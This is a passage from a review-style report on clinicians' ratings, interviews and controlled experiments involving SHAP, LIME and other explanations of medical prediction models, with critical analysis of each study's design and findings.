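The closest evidence comes from the apartment experiment, whose participants had experience in data science. LIME might attribute one apartment's low price to a value of F1 below 0.26 and another's to a value between 0.26 and 0.36. Both charts could be right because the apartments fell into different bins, but many participants found the changing ranges inconsistent and confusing. One accepted the reason once Jalali and colleagues had explained it, but had not been able to work it out from the charts. These participants could not tell a legitimate difference between two explanations from a defect,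 and a lay reader who saw two runs disagree would have even less knowledge to judge by.

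## Ratings, interviews and reviews: what clinicians say about the explanations

Unlike most lay readers, clinicians can check an explanation against what they know about the disease. Several research teams have asked clinicians to rate explanations or interviewed them about SHAP, LIME and similar methods. Most of these studies are small, and they mostly record what clinicians prefer and how well they think they understand the explanations.

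### Ten clinicians and four displays

Hossain and colleagues built software for training and monitoring heart-disease models, then tested its explanations with ten cardiologists and internists who had 3 to 15 years of experience. In 30-minute sessions, each clinician looked at three anonymized patient cases with four kinds of explanation, rated each kind from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful), and commented on it in an interview.

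| Explanation | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP global plot | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual statements | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| LIME chart | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | not reported | not reported |

The clinicians liked the global plot because it showed at once what mattered most. They criticized LIME as "too abstract for clinical decisions without additional training".

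The reported scores don't show whether clinicians find SHAP easier to use than LIME, because the scores for SHAP's waterfall plot are missing. That plot is local, like the LIME chart, while SHAP's global plot looks the same for all three patients. A waterfall score of 4.4 would have been evidence in SHAP's favour, while a score of 3.0 would have suggested that clinicians find local charts hard to use, whichever method produces them.

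It is also unclear what the clinicians saw labelled as LIME. Hossain and colleagues describe LIME as a source of "local counterfactual views", giving the example that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL lowers the predicted risk. LIME produces bars, not statements of this kind. The example is nearly identical to the one given for the counterfactual statements, which scored 1.1 points higher than LIME. The paper prints both kinds of SHAP plot but no LIME chart, so readers cannot check whether the clinicians saw a standard one.

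The main concern with the small sample is that ten people may not represent clinicians in general. Hossain and colleagues do not report how they recruited the participants, or whether they varied the order of the explanations. The gap between 4.5 and 3.1 is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is nearly five times its standard error if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent. The gap of 0.3 between the global plot and the counterfactuals could easily be due to chance.

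They report good agreement among the raters, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But if each clinician gave one rating to each of the three explanations in the table, the published averages and standard deviations imply an alpha of only about 0.45. The higher figure may include ratings missing from the table, such as separate scores for each patient or the scores for the waterfall plot.

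The remark about training is weak evidence too. Hossain and colleagues do not say how many clinicians shared this view, and in their table they word it differently, describing LIME as too technical for routine use "without additional support". That could mean a better legend or a colleague to ask rather than training. The pilot included no training, so it cannot show whether training would have raised LIME's score.

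Finally, none of the clinicians had to make a diagnosis or answer a question with a right answer. One comment suggests that a high rating can come from misreading an explanation. A clinician praised the counterfactual statements because "I can tell the patient what to change", but those statements predict the model's output, not the patient's health.

### Preferring a chart before understanding it

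In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) avoided the mismatch between global and local explanations. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned system that would warn of worsening heart failure. All 15 saw the same prediction for the same patient, based on seven laboratory values. The researchers explained it with a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and an *Anchors* rule, which states conditions that are enough for the model to make a particular prediction. The study did not include LIME.

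Twelve participants ranked SHAP first. Its average rank was about 1.3, compared with 2.2 for the counterfactuals and 2.5 for Anchors. Participants liked the bars and colours, which they could take in quickly. Many were reassured that the longest bar belonged to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain that they would have picked themselves.

One cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Several others found the axis labels and units unclear until the interviewer briefly explained them. When Haas and colleagues coded the transcripts, they found misunderstandings or confusion about the SHAP chart, the most popular explanation, in seven interviews, about the counterfactuals in six and about Anchors in four. Even so, 14 of the 15 said that the SHAP chart improved their understanding of the prediction.

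Interviewers also introduced each explanation before asking about it, so the rankings reflect what staff thought after some help. A short introduction was apparently enough to make the chart feel clear, but nobody then checked whether staff could say what a bar measured or what baseline it started from.

Some answers suggest that the participants might have struggled with the SHAP chart. Nine responded positively when asked what the SHAP chart showed about the reliability of the prediction. A SHAP chart contains no estimate of reliability, and it divides a wrong prediction among the features in the same way as a right one. It can give a clinician reason to doubt a prediction only if an implausible feature has a long bar. One cardiologist also said they would consider the chart when choosing medication doses, although the bars do not measure the effect of any treatment.

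Participants were more alert to this danger with the counterfactuals. One thought the table showed which therapies to pursue. Another warned that it might lead someone to wrongly give a transfusion just to raise the patient's haemoglobin. An internist pointed out that doctors cannot influence NT-proBNP directly. Six participants at first mistook the three alternative scenarios for measurements taken over time, which a line of text above the table could probably prevent.

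The interviews lasted about half an hour and covered one patient. One of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype, which may have made the interviewees more polite about it. The study is good evidence that experienced cardiologists can like a SHAP chart without knowing what its numbers mean, but it doesn't show that they would prefer SHAP to LIME, which also draws coloured bars.

Haas and colleagues describe an earlier survey that did include LIME, in which 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, compared it with Grad-CAM on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM produces heat maps from the inner layers of a neural network. The clinicians rated the two methods about equally for clinical relevance and comprehensibility but generally preferred Grad-CAM, partly for its richer visual detail. The survey provides little evidence about how clinicians would read LIME's bar charts for patient records.

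### Raters who disagree with each other

Averages can hide large differences between clinicians. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked five infectious-disease specialists and five emergency doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital treatment or could go home. The doctors first watched a training video on how to read three kinds of explanation. Two of them, SHAP and AraucanaXAI, explained the same black-box model. AraucanaXAI fits a small decision tree around the case, and the tree can be turned into if-then rules. The third came from a Bayesian network, a separate model that people can inspect directly.

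Each doctor saw ten real cases and gave every explanation two ratings from 1 to 6, one for how intuitively understandable it was and one for how much it helped them make a proper decision. Overall, the doctors liked SHAP best because it was simple.

The doctors worked in pairs, one from each specialty, and the members of each pair rated the same ten cases independently. Bergomi and colleagues measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. No pair reached 0.4, the threshold for moderate agreement, for any of the methods. A hospital therefore could not assume from a chart's average rating that a particular doctor would like it.

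Rank correlations between the two ratings were also above 0.45 overall. This may be because doctors can act only on what they understand. But someone with a good general impression of a chart may also score it highly on every question, so a second rating adds less evidence than it appears to.

Bergomi and colleagues also checked fidelity by counting how often each explanation led to the same predicted class as the model. SHAP agreed in all 50 cases and AraucanaXAI in 48. SHAP was bound to agree every time because its bars always add up to the model's output.

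The most worrying result is that the doctors agreed with the model in 86% of cases on average, although Bergomi and colleagues had deliberately made half of its predictions wrong. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the incorrect ones.

The study does not show that the explanations caused this, because it had no comparison group without them. The doctors also saw the correct predictions first, to avoid putting them off, and this may have taught them to trust the model before its errors began. In addition, a prediction counted as "incorrect" if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and another doctor might reasonably have decided otherwise.

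### The same SHAP values in seven formats

Clinicians' ratings of SHAP depend partly on how its output is displayed. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a system that reads transcripts of psychiatric interviews and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. They trained it on more than 900 transcripts from 24 clinics. Standard SHAP output for such a system gives an attribution to each word or word fragment, so a clinician sees either a bar chart of isolated words or a transcript with coloured highlighting.

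Fong and colleagues worked with clinicians on alternative formats. The interview covers 15 groups of symptoms, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt, in a fixed order, so they averaged the SHAP values within each group and drew one bar per group. They also extracted the sentences that pushed the prediction most strongly towards high risk, and had a language model write short narratives with a quotation from the patient. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants then rated how interpretable each format was.

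| Format | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Narratives for several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Selected sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one narrative | 4.32 |

The four formats with written sentences all scored significantly higher than the two standard ones but did not differ significantly from each other, so their order at the bottom of the table is not a reliable ranking. In a follow-up with only five raters, the combined chart and narrative scored 6.0 out of 7 for matching how clinicians understand symptoms, and the bar chart of words scored 2.0.

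All seven formats are based on SHAP, but their ratings range from 2.18 to 4.32. This range is wider than the gap between the SHAP global plot and LIME in Hossain and colleagues' pilot, so a study that compares two methods in different formats may mostly measure the effect of the formats.

The preferred formats also omit or add information. The selected sentences show only what pushed the prediction towards high risk, so a clinician would not see what counted against it. The narratives contain wording that SHAP did not produce, and an automated check found contradictions in about 7% of their statements. The raters did no task that could show whether these problems misled them. The questionnaire may also have encouraged generous scores, since it called the system's accuracy "very exciting" and invited respondents to become advisers on the paper.

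### When two explanations conflict

LIME's explanations can vary from run to run, and LIME and SHAP can give conflicting explanations for the same patient. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked how much this would bother clinicians. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units for 45 to 60 minutes each.

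The participants looked at a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead when a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, it listed the three main factors behind the alert according to "Method 1" and "Method 2". For the first patient, Method 1's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, but Method 2 did not list that sign. For the second patient, both methods listed the sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

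Rahman and colleagues conclude that such conflicts were not a major concern to clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. Six participants trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A nurse said they would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong. Three participants noted that different explanations could lead to the same decision. In intensive care, that decision is often to go and examine the patient.

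The senior doctor who said that disagreement between the methods was not an issue also said that information out of context was enough "to make me less certain". Another senior doctor found Method 2 more sensible because it fitted their own view of the patient. Twelve of the 14 interviewees linked their trust to whether the system agreed with their own thinking. Clinicians who see two conflicting explanations may therefore believe the one they already agree with, regardless of which is more faithful to the model.

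The reassuring conclusion also depends on the alerts being correct. Both alerts in the study were, but a nurse on the ward cannot tell in time whether an alert is correct. Conflicting explanations might usefully warn the nurse of a false alarm, or they might give the nurse two chances to find a plausible reason for it. Rahman and colleagues did not include a wrong prediction, so their interviews cannot distinguish these possibilities. They also did not show anyone two different explanations from the same method, which might look more like a malfunction than a disagreement between methods.

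### What hospital staff ask for

The results of single studies like these depend heavily on their prototypes. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies, published between 2020 and June 2024, of what hospital staff think of such systems. All of them used interviews or focus groups, and most concerned tools not yet in use.

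The review's table lists seven studies that used SHAP, although its text gives the number as five. In four studies, participants had trouble with SHAP plots or values. Clinicians in one study complained that the plot had too many dots. In another, a participant looking at Shapley values said, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician".

Three studies used LIME, but only one reported what participants thought of it. In that study, seven physicians saw LIME highlights on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They liked being able to turn the highlights on and off, but they could not tell how the highlighted areas affected the severity score. They also wrongly assumed that the vital signs and laboratory results on the same screen had contributed to the score. In only one study in the review did participants give their opinions of several methods side by side, including LIME and SHAP,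 and the results did not identify a favourite. That study dealt with predicting epileptic seizures, where doctors have little established knowledge to compare an explanation with.

In nine studies, staff wanted explanations mainly to check the system's output. They tended to accept a prediction when its main factors matched what they knew, and to rely on their own judgement when they could not follow the reasoning. One of the studies found that developers hoped explanations would reveal new knowledge, while clinicians used them to confirm what they already knew. Checking explanations against existing knowledge is a sensible way to catch a model that relies on something absurd. It works less well when a wrong prediction comes with familiar risk factors, or when an accurate explanation shows something true but unexpected.

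Van Dort and colleagues also collected design requests. Some are easier to meet with one method than the other, and some go beyond what either can provide.

| Request | Studies | Consequence for LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Information that staff can act on | 8 | Neither method estimates the effect of a treatment |
| Clinical context beside the explanation | 4 | The screen must show which data the model used |
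| Similar features grouped together | 3 | SHAP bars can be added up into one bar per group without changing the total |
| Whole-number percentages that are not negative and add up to 100 | 2 | SHAP bars add up to the gap from the baseline, and both methods need a way to show factors that lower the risk |
| No very small contributions | 1 | LIME already limits the number of bars, while SHAP has to combine the small ones into a remainder |

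The most frequent request, and the hardest to meet, was for guidance on what to do next. In some studies, staff asked to see which of the listed factors they could change. A developer could easily mark these on a SHAP chart, for example by marking blood pressure but not age, but this would encourage clinicians to read the length of a bar as the benefit of treatment. A safer design would take its recommendations from clinical guidelines or trials and keep them visibly separate from the attributions.

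Participants in nine studies also talked about learning to use the systems. In three of the hospitals where a tool was already running, some staff still did not understand the model or its features, and one team found that the time needed to explain its prototype was itself a barrier. Other staff were content to know which values to look at and why. What staff need to learn probably depends on whether they will use the chart as a prompt to examine the patient or as an argument for a particular decision.

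### How clinical papers use SHAP and LIME

In most clinical papers that contain SHAP or LIME charts, no clinicians evaluated the charts. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies that used AI to detect or predict kidney disease. Only 16 reported an explicit explanation method. Five of these used SHAP, two used SHAP and LIME together, and none used LIME alone. None of the studies with explanations tested them thoroughly with clinicians. Two other studies compared a model's performance with clinicians' or experts' judgement, but neither included explanations.

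Explanations are more common in some other fields. Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models for Clinical Depression*, found that 70% of 20 studies on detecting depression used SHAP. Models had better predictive performance scores in studies that combined SHAP with LIME. Applying either method to a finished model does not change its predictions, and Trelles and colleagues think the better scores reflect more careful research in general.

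*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026) counted 64 studies with some form of explanation. SHAP was the most common method, ahead of LIME. Most explanations were global rankings of features rather than explanations for individual patients, and few studies connected them to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. Much of SHAP's popularity in research on intensive care sepsis therefore comes from figures in journal articles that describe a model to other researchers.

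When researchers evaluate explanations, they often compare them with published medical knowledge. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *literature-grounded* evaluation. According to Haas and colleagues' summary of a review of 213 cardiac studies, almost half of the studies did not evaluate their explanations. Most of the others relied on the literature, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

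Comparing an explanation with the literature tests whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. In the earlier asthma example, a chart that showed the model's error would fail this test, while one that hid it would pass. A model can also predict poorly even when its explanation looks right. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (Nguyen and Mittal, 2026) used SHAP partly to support "clinical face validity", and SHAP identified plausible predictors of a long stay in intensive care, such as kidney problems and low oxygen. When tested on patients from an earlier period, the model explained less than 4% of the variation in length of stay.

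Stability checks also appear to be uncommon, because they would count as quantitative metrics, which only a small share of the cardiac studies used. A 2025 review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, likewise found that evaluation was mostly qualitative and that researchers did not consistently ensure robustness.

In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) decided in advance to compare the top five SHAP features of their three best models, and to treat a Jaccard index of at least 0.60 as a sign of consistency. Two lists of five must share four features to pass, because sharing three gives only 3/7, or 0.43. This is a demanding test of whether different models rely on the same features, but it does not measure whether an explanation would change if someone ran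 it again.

### Why popularity is not evidence of understanding

SHAP's lead over LIME in these reviews reflects the choices of model builders. Tree SHAP suits the many clinical models that are collections of decision trees trained on tables of patient data. Nguyen and Mittal chose tree-based models partly because SHAP can interpret them. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) notes that SHAP is also convenient because it offers both global and local explanations, and presents LIME as a possible complement.

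These are good reasons for a developer to choose SHAP, but none depends on whether a doctor can understand the result. Clinical researchers sometimes assume that doctors can. Algeffari and colleagues, for example, write in their introduction that SHAP and LIME make a model's outputs easier for clinicians to understand and trust. Developers chose SHAP without input from the cardiologist who did not know what a SHAP value was or the hospital staff who struggled with the plots in Van Dort and colleagues' review.

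Popularity also affects how many problems researchers find. Four studies in that review reported difficulties with SHAP, while only one reported any views on LIME. Researchers have asked clinicians about LIME too rarely to conclude that it is easier to read.

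## Controlled experiments with clinicians: what explanations do to decisions

To learn how an explanation affects clinicians' decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it, because ratings and interviews show only what clinicians think of it. For SHAP, the most direct comparison is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment on ordering blood before surgery.

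### Ordering blood before surgery

The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the output of a decision-support system, and decided again. One version of the system gave only its result, another added SHAP values, and a third added SHAP values and an interpretation in clinical terms. Each version came with six cases, and the researchers balanced the order of the versions so that practice would not favour any of them.

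They measured acceptance by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (system's advice − first decision)

A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the doctor adopted it fully.

| Average over 63 clinicians | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
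| Trust (questionnaire total) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (questionnaire total) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Usability scores differed significantly between versions (p < 0.001 on a Friedman test, which compares how each person's scores rank across the versions). Trust and satisfaction also differed significantly between versions within each group (residents, fellows and senior faculty). Acceptance rose significantly among the 43 residents (p = 0.004) and the 11 faculty members (p = 0.001), but not among the nine fellows (p = 0.135), who had followed the bare result more than the others.

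Results also differed by department. Among the 14 emergency doctors, acceptance rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and to 0.83 with the interpretation. Among the 20 clinicians from surgical departments, it rose from 0.48 to 0.50 with SHAP and to 0.58 with the interpretation, but the change was not significant (p = 0.67). But the surgical group's satisfaction rose from 18.0 to 31.0, about as much as the other clinicians' did.

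The version that did best combined SHAP with a clinical interpretation. No group saw the interpretation without SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether the SHAP values added anything to it. The result supports adding clinical text to SHAP, but not replacing SHAP with text. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the interpretation's wording from that of any extra medical information it may have supplied.

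More importantly, none of the four outcomes measures whether the blood order was right. Suppose a patient needs 2 units, the doctor orders 2, and the system wrongly recommends 6. At a weight of 0.50, the doctor would change the order to 4 units. At 0.73, the weight for the version clinicians trusted most, the doctor would order nearly 5.

### A simpler calculation, as a chart and as text

The first in a series of experiments on cancer referrals tested an algorithm's risk estimates without explanations. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, showed 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a published risk algorithm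 that the researchers did not name to them, and answered again.

The GPs changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time and reversed their decision 3% of the time. Their decisions became more consistent with the national guideline, which recommends referral at a risk of 3% or more (odds ratio 1.45). But because the researchers used QCancer's own score to decide which patients met that threshold, a GP who moved towards the algorithm would usually count as having improved. This measure is therefore closer to a measure of acceptance than of accuracy.

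In a follow-up, Bence Pálfi and colleagues (2023) gave GPs a bar chart showing how much each feature weighed in the prediction, based on the model's coefficients. The chart increased neither trust in the algorithm nor use of its advice. The researchers speculated that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested that idea by comparing SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1. It changes one feature at a time to a baseline value and records the change in the prediction:

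attribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the patient's sex. One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker called Joyce Acorn, had a predicted risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer of 31.9%. Resetting her difficulty swallowing to "no" lowered it by 30.8 percentage points, and resetting her age instead lowered it by 28.7 points. The reductions for indigestion, smoking and loss of appetite, each reset separately, were 22.1, 17.7 and 11.3 points.

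Those five figures add up to about 111 points, more than three times her total risk. Each is correct for a separate what-if question, but the effects compound, so a reader can't add them like SHAP bars. For the sickness score used earlier, Occlusion-1 gives fever −3, the same as LIME with a very narrow kernel.

Rago and colleagues recruited 69 medical students and members of the public, 94 of whom they included in the analysis. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients and Occlusion-1 explanations for two others. Half the participants got Occlusion-1 as a chart and half as sentences, such as one giving the increase in risk from difficulty swallowing. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation, then tried to pick the correct definition of its percentages from four options. The percentages of correct answers below are converted from the researchers' estimated odds.

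| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (0 to 10): SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Felt understanding: Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Felt understanding: Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Correct definition chosen: SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Correct definition chosen: Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |

Both groups felt that they understood the Occlusion-1 text significantly better than the SHAP chart. When both methods appeared as charts, the difference was not significant in either group, which suggests that people were responding to the sentences more than to the simpler calculation. The public also trusted the Occlusion-1 text more than the SHAP chart. The students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart, but not the Occlusion-1 text. The experiment did not test SHAP as text, because Rago and colleagues could not find wording that was both faithful to the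 calculation and easy to follow.

Guessing among the four definitions would be right 25% of the time, and only the students' score for Occlusion-1 was reliably above that. The two methods did not differ significantly. Most participants could still see which bar was longest and name the most important feature, even without knowing what the bar's length measured. On these questions, 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three of four right.

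The definition task may have underestimated participants' understanding of SHAP. One of the wrong options described a feature's percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with that feature, which is a fair informal reading of a SHAP bar. However, the previous page had shown a description very close to the correct option above each chart.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

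Clinicians who see an explanation normally see the model's prediction too, so any benefit may come from the prediction alone. Rago and colleagues cite an experiment in which intensive-care doctors made prescribing decisions. Adding an explanation that scored the features, as LIME and SHAP do, brought no benefit over showing the prediction alone.

Other experiments that separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction used medical images, with heat maps or similar pictures as explanations. They are evidence about how clinicians use explanations, not about LIME or SHAP charts. In one experiment summarized in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat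 map was not statistically significant.

A larger experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), did find that explanations helped. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and the gain was unrelated to their self-reported experience. So explanations can improve specialists' decisions, at least when developers design them to resemble a specialist's own reasoning.

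An average can also hide people who did worse with the explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each participant judged 65 images without help, then with the model's estimate, then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

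The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, though this further drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). Adding the explanation reduced the error for six people, by up to 7.1 days, and increased it for four, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who said afterwards that the explanations were helpful were mostly those who had improved (the correlation between helpfulness and the change in error was −0.74).

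Part of this spread could be ordinary variation between sessions, which the experiment couldn't measure because nobody repeated the task without an explanation. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the small average gain. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that an explanation affects all clinicians in the same way.

Nicolson and colleagues also proposed a better measure than acceptance. They count reliance as *appropriate* if a person moves towards the model's estimate when it is more accurate than their own first estimate, and does not move towards it when it isn't. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the prediction alone and 69.2% with the explanation, but the difference was again not significant. Participants' confidence rose slightly but significantly.

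### Rejecting wrong advice

The main safety argument for explanations, as Nagendran, Festor and colleagues describe it in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, is that an explanation gives a doctor the context to reject an unsafe recommendation. An experiment can test this only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases with correct advice, so its positive result doesn't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

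In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians model predictions about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 without, and that each reviewed nine cases. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

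According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians' accuracy without help was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with heat maps as explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not reverse the drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density.

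This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, but a SHAP chart might make the same fault easier to see. A long bar labelled "age over 80" shows the bad reason directly, whereas a clinician looking at a highlighted patch of bone has to work out that it stands for age. No experiment appears to have compared the two. The closest evidence, from the COVID-19 study described earlier, is discouraging because doctors who had SHAP among their explanations still accepted most of the model's wrong predictions.

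In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested lay people and doctors on skin images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Participants saw the model's prediction alone or with one of three additions, none of them a LIME or SHAP chart: a heat map, similar images, or a written rationale from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

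The 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas. Each saw 12 images, and the model was wrong about two of them. The table shows how much the model's help changed their accuracy.

| Lay people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

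All three additions made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Written text had the largest effect in both cases, and when the model was wrong, it led to significantly worse decisions than the bare prediction did (p = 0.035). It still gave the best overall accuracy, because the model was right 10 times out of 12. If the effects stayed the same for a worse model, the text would lose its advantage over the bare prediction once the model was right less than about 58% of the time. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy without helping people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

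The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease, with about 30 common conditions mixed in with four main ones. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the doctors. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence.

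That may be true, but the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without help. Someone who would have got a case wrong anyway can't lose accuracy by following wrong advice, so the experiment could detect little harm. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. A larger share of students than doctors were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as being right only when the model was right. But this measure has a similar weakness, because a person who ignored the model would also count as deferential if they didn't know the answers to the two or so cases it got wrong.

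The doctors gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the written rationale (17.7), though the difference was not significant. But their confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy when they had the rationale (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08).

The share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when doctors saw the model's answer and written rationale before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. Final accuracy did not differ overall between the two orders. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, which keeps a record of their independent judgment.

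### Can clinicians learn to read the charts?

One response to clinicians' difficulties is to train them. This assumes that the obstacle is unfamiliar notation, which doctors have learned to read before, as with electrocardiograms. It also assumes that a reasonable amount of teaching would remove the obstacle, and that clinicians who read the chart correctly would make better decisions.

Some evidence supports the first premise. The cardiologists Haas and colleagues interviewed said the SHAP chart made sense once someone had explained the axis labels. Nguyen and Mittal, who built models for intensive care, warn that untrained readers can misinterpret SHAP explanations, although they did not test this. In the experiment on blood orders, however, clinicians did not feel that SHAP required more learning. They rated their agreement that they had needed to learn a lot before using the system at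 an average of 2.37 out of 5 with the result alone and 2.22 with SHAP.

That finding can support either side, because the chart may have been easy or the clinicians may not have realized what they had missed. The medical students, for example, felt they understood SHAP fairly well but did no better than chance at choosing its definition. If the clinicians were similarly unaware, notation is not the only difficulty, and people who feel no need for training are unlikely to seek it.

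No published trial appears to have taught clinicians to read SHAP or LIME charts and compared their decisions with those of untrained colleagues, so whether such training would work is untested. The nearest study is *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, in which nurses received one hour of training for a scheduling tool that used SHAP. Afterwards, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed the explanations, and those who used them more were more satisfied. But the researchers did not check whether the nurses read the explanations correctly, had no untrained comparison group, and were studying work rosters rather than diagnoses.

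Brief instruction has not been enough in other experiments. The sonographers received written instructions and demonstration videos, yet some still found the explanations confusing. The doctors in the COVID-19 study also watched a training video and still accepted many wrong predictions. A full course might work better, since learning to read electrocardiograms also takes more than a short video.

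A more basic problem with the comparison to electrocardiograms is that a SHAP bar describes a model, while an electrocardiogram measures the patient. Electrocardiogram conventions are also the same in every hospital, but the meaning of a SHAP bar depends on the baseline and the treatment of correlated features, which may differ between two tools on the same ward. Doctors would need to learn the general idea and then check these details for each tool. Even if they read the bars perfectly, they could not tell from them whether the prediction was correct.

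Practice with feedback may teach clinicians something more useful than how to read a chart's notation. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that the GPs' first estimates moved closer to the algorithm's over the 20 cases, without any lesson. To test whether chart training helps, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to a course or no course, include cases in which the model is wrong, and repeat the test some weeks later.

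### Should the tool translate itself?

Others would adapt the software instead. On this view, clinicians need to know what an explanation means for the patient, not the units in which the algorithm produced it. If the tool can express the same content in clinical terms without distorting it, clinicians won't need training, and their decisions should improve because they can compare the reasons with what they know.

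The experiment on blood orders is the best evidence for this position, since the version with a clinical interpretation came first on every outcome. User ratings in *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* also support it. Participants gave explanations an average clarity score of 8.09 when a language model turned SHAP output into plain language, compared with 6.39 for the baseline system. The new system also adapted to users' emotions, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

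The same study reports that the narratives helped clinicians grasp the "causal reasoning" behind the predictions, but SHAP values contain no causal reasoning about the patient. If the narratives gave readers the impression that SHAP values do, they were clearer than the chart because they claimed more than it could support.

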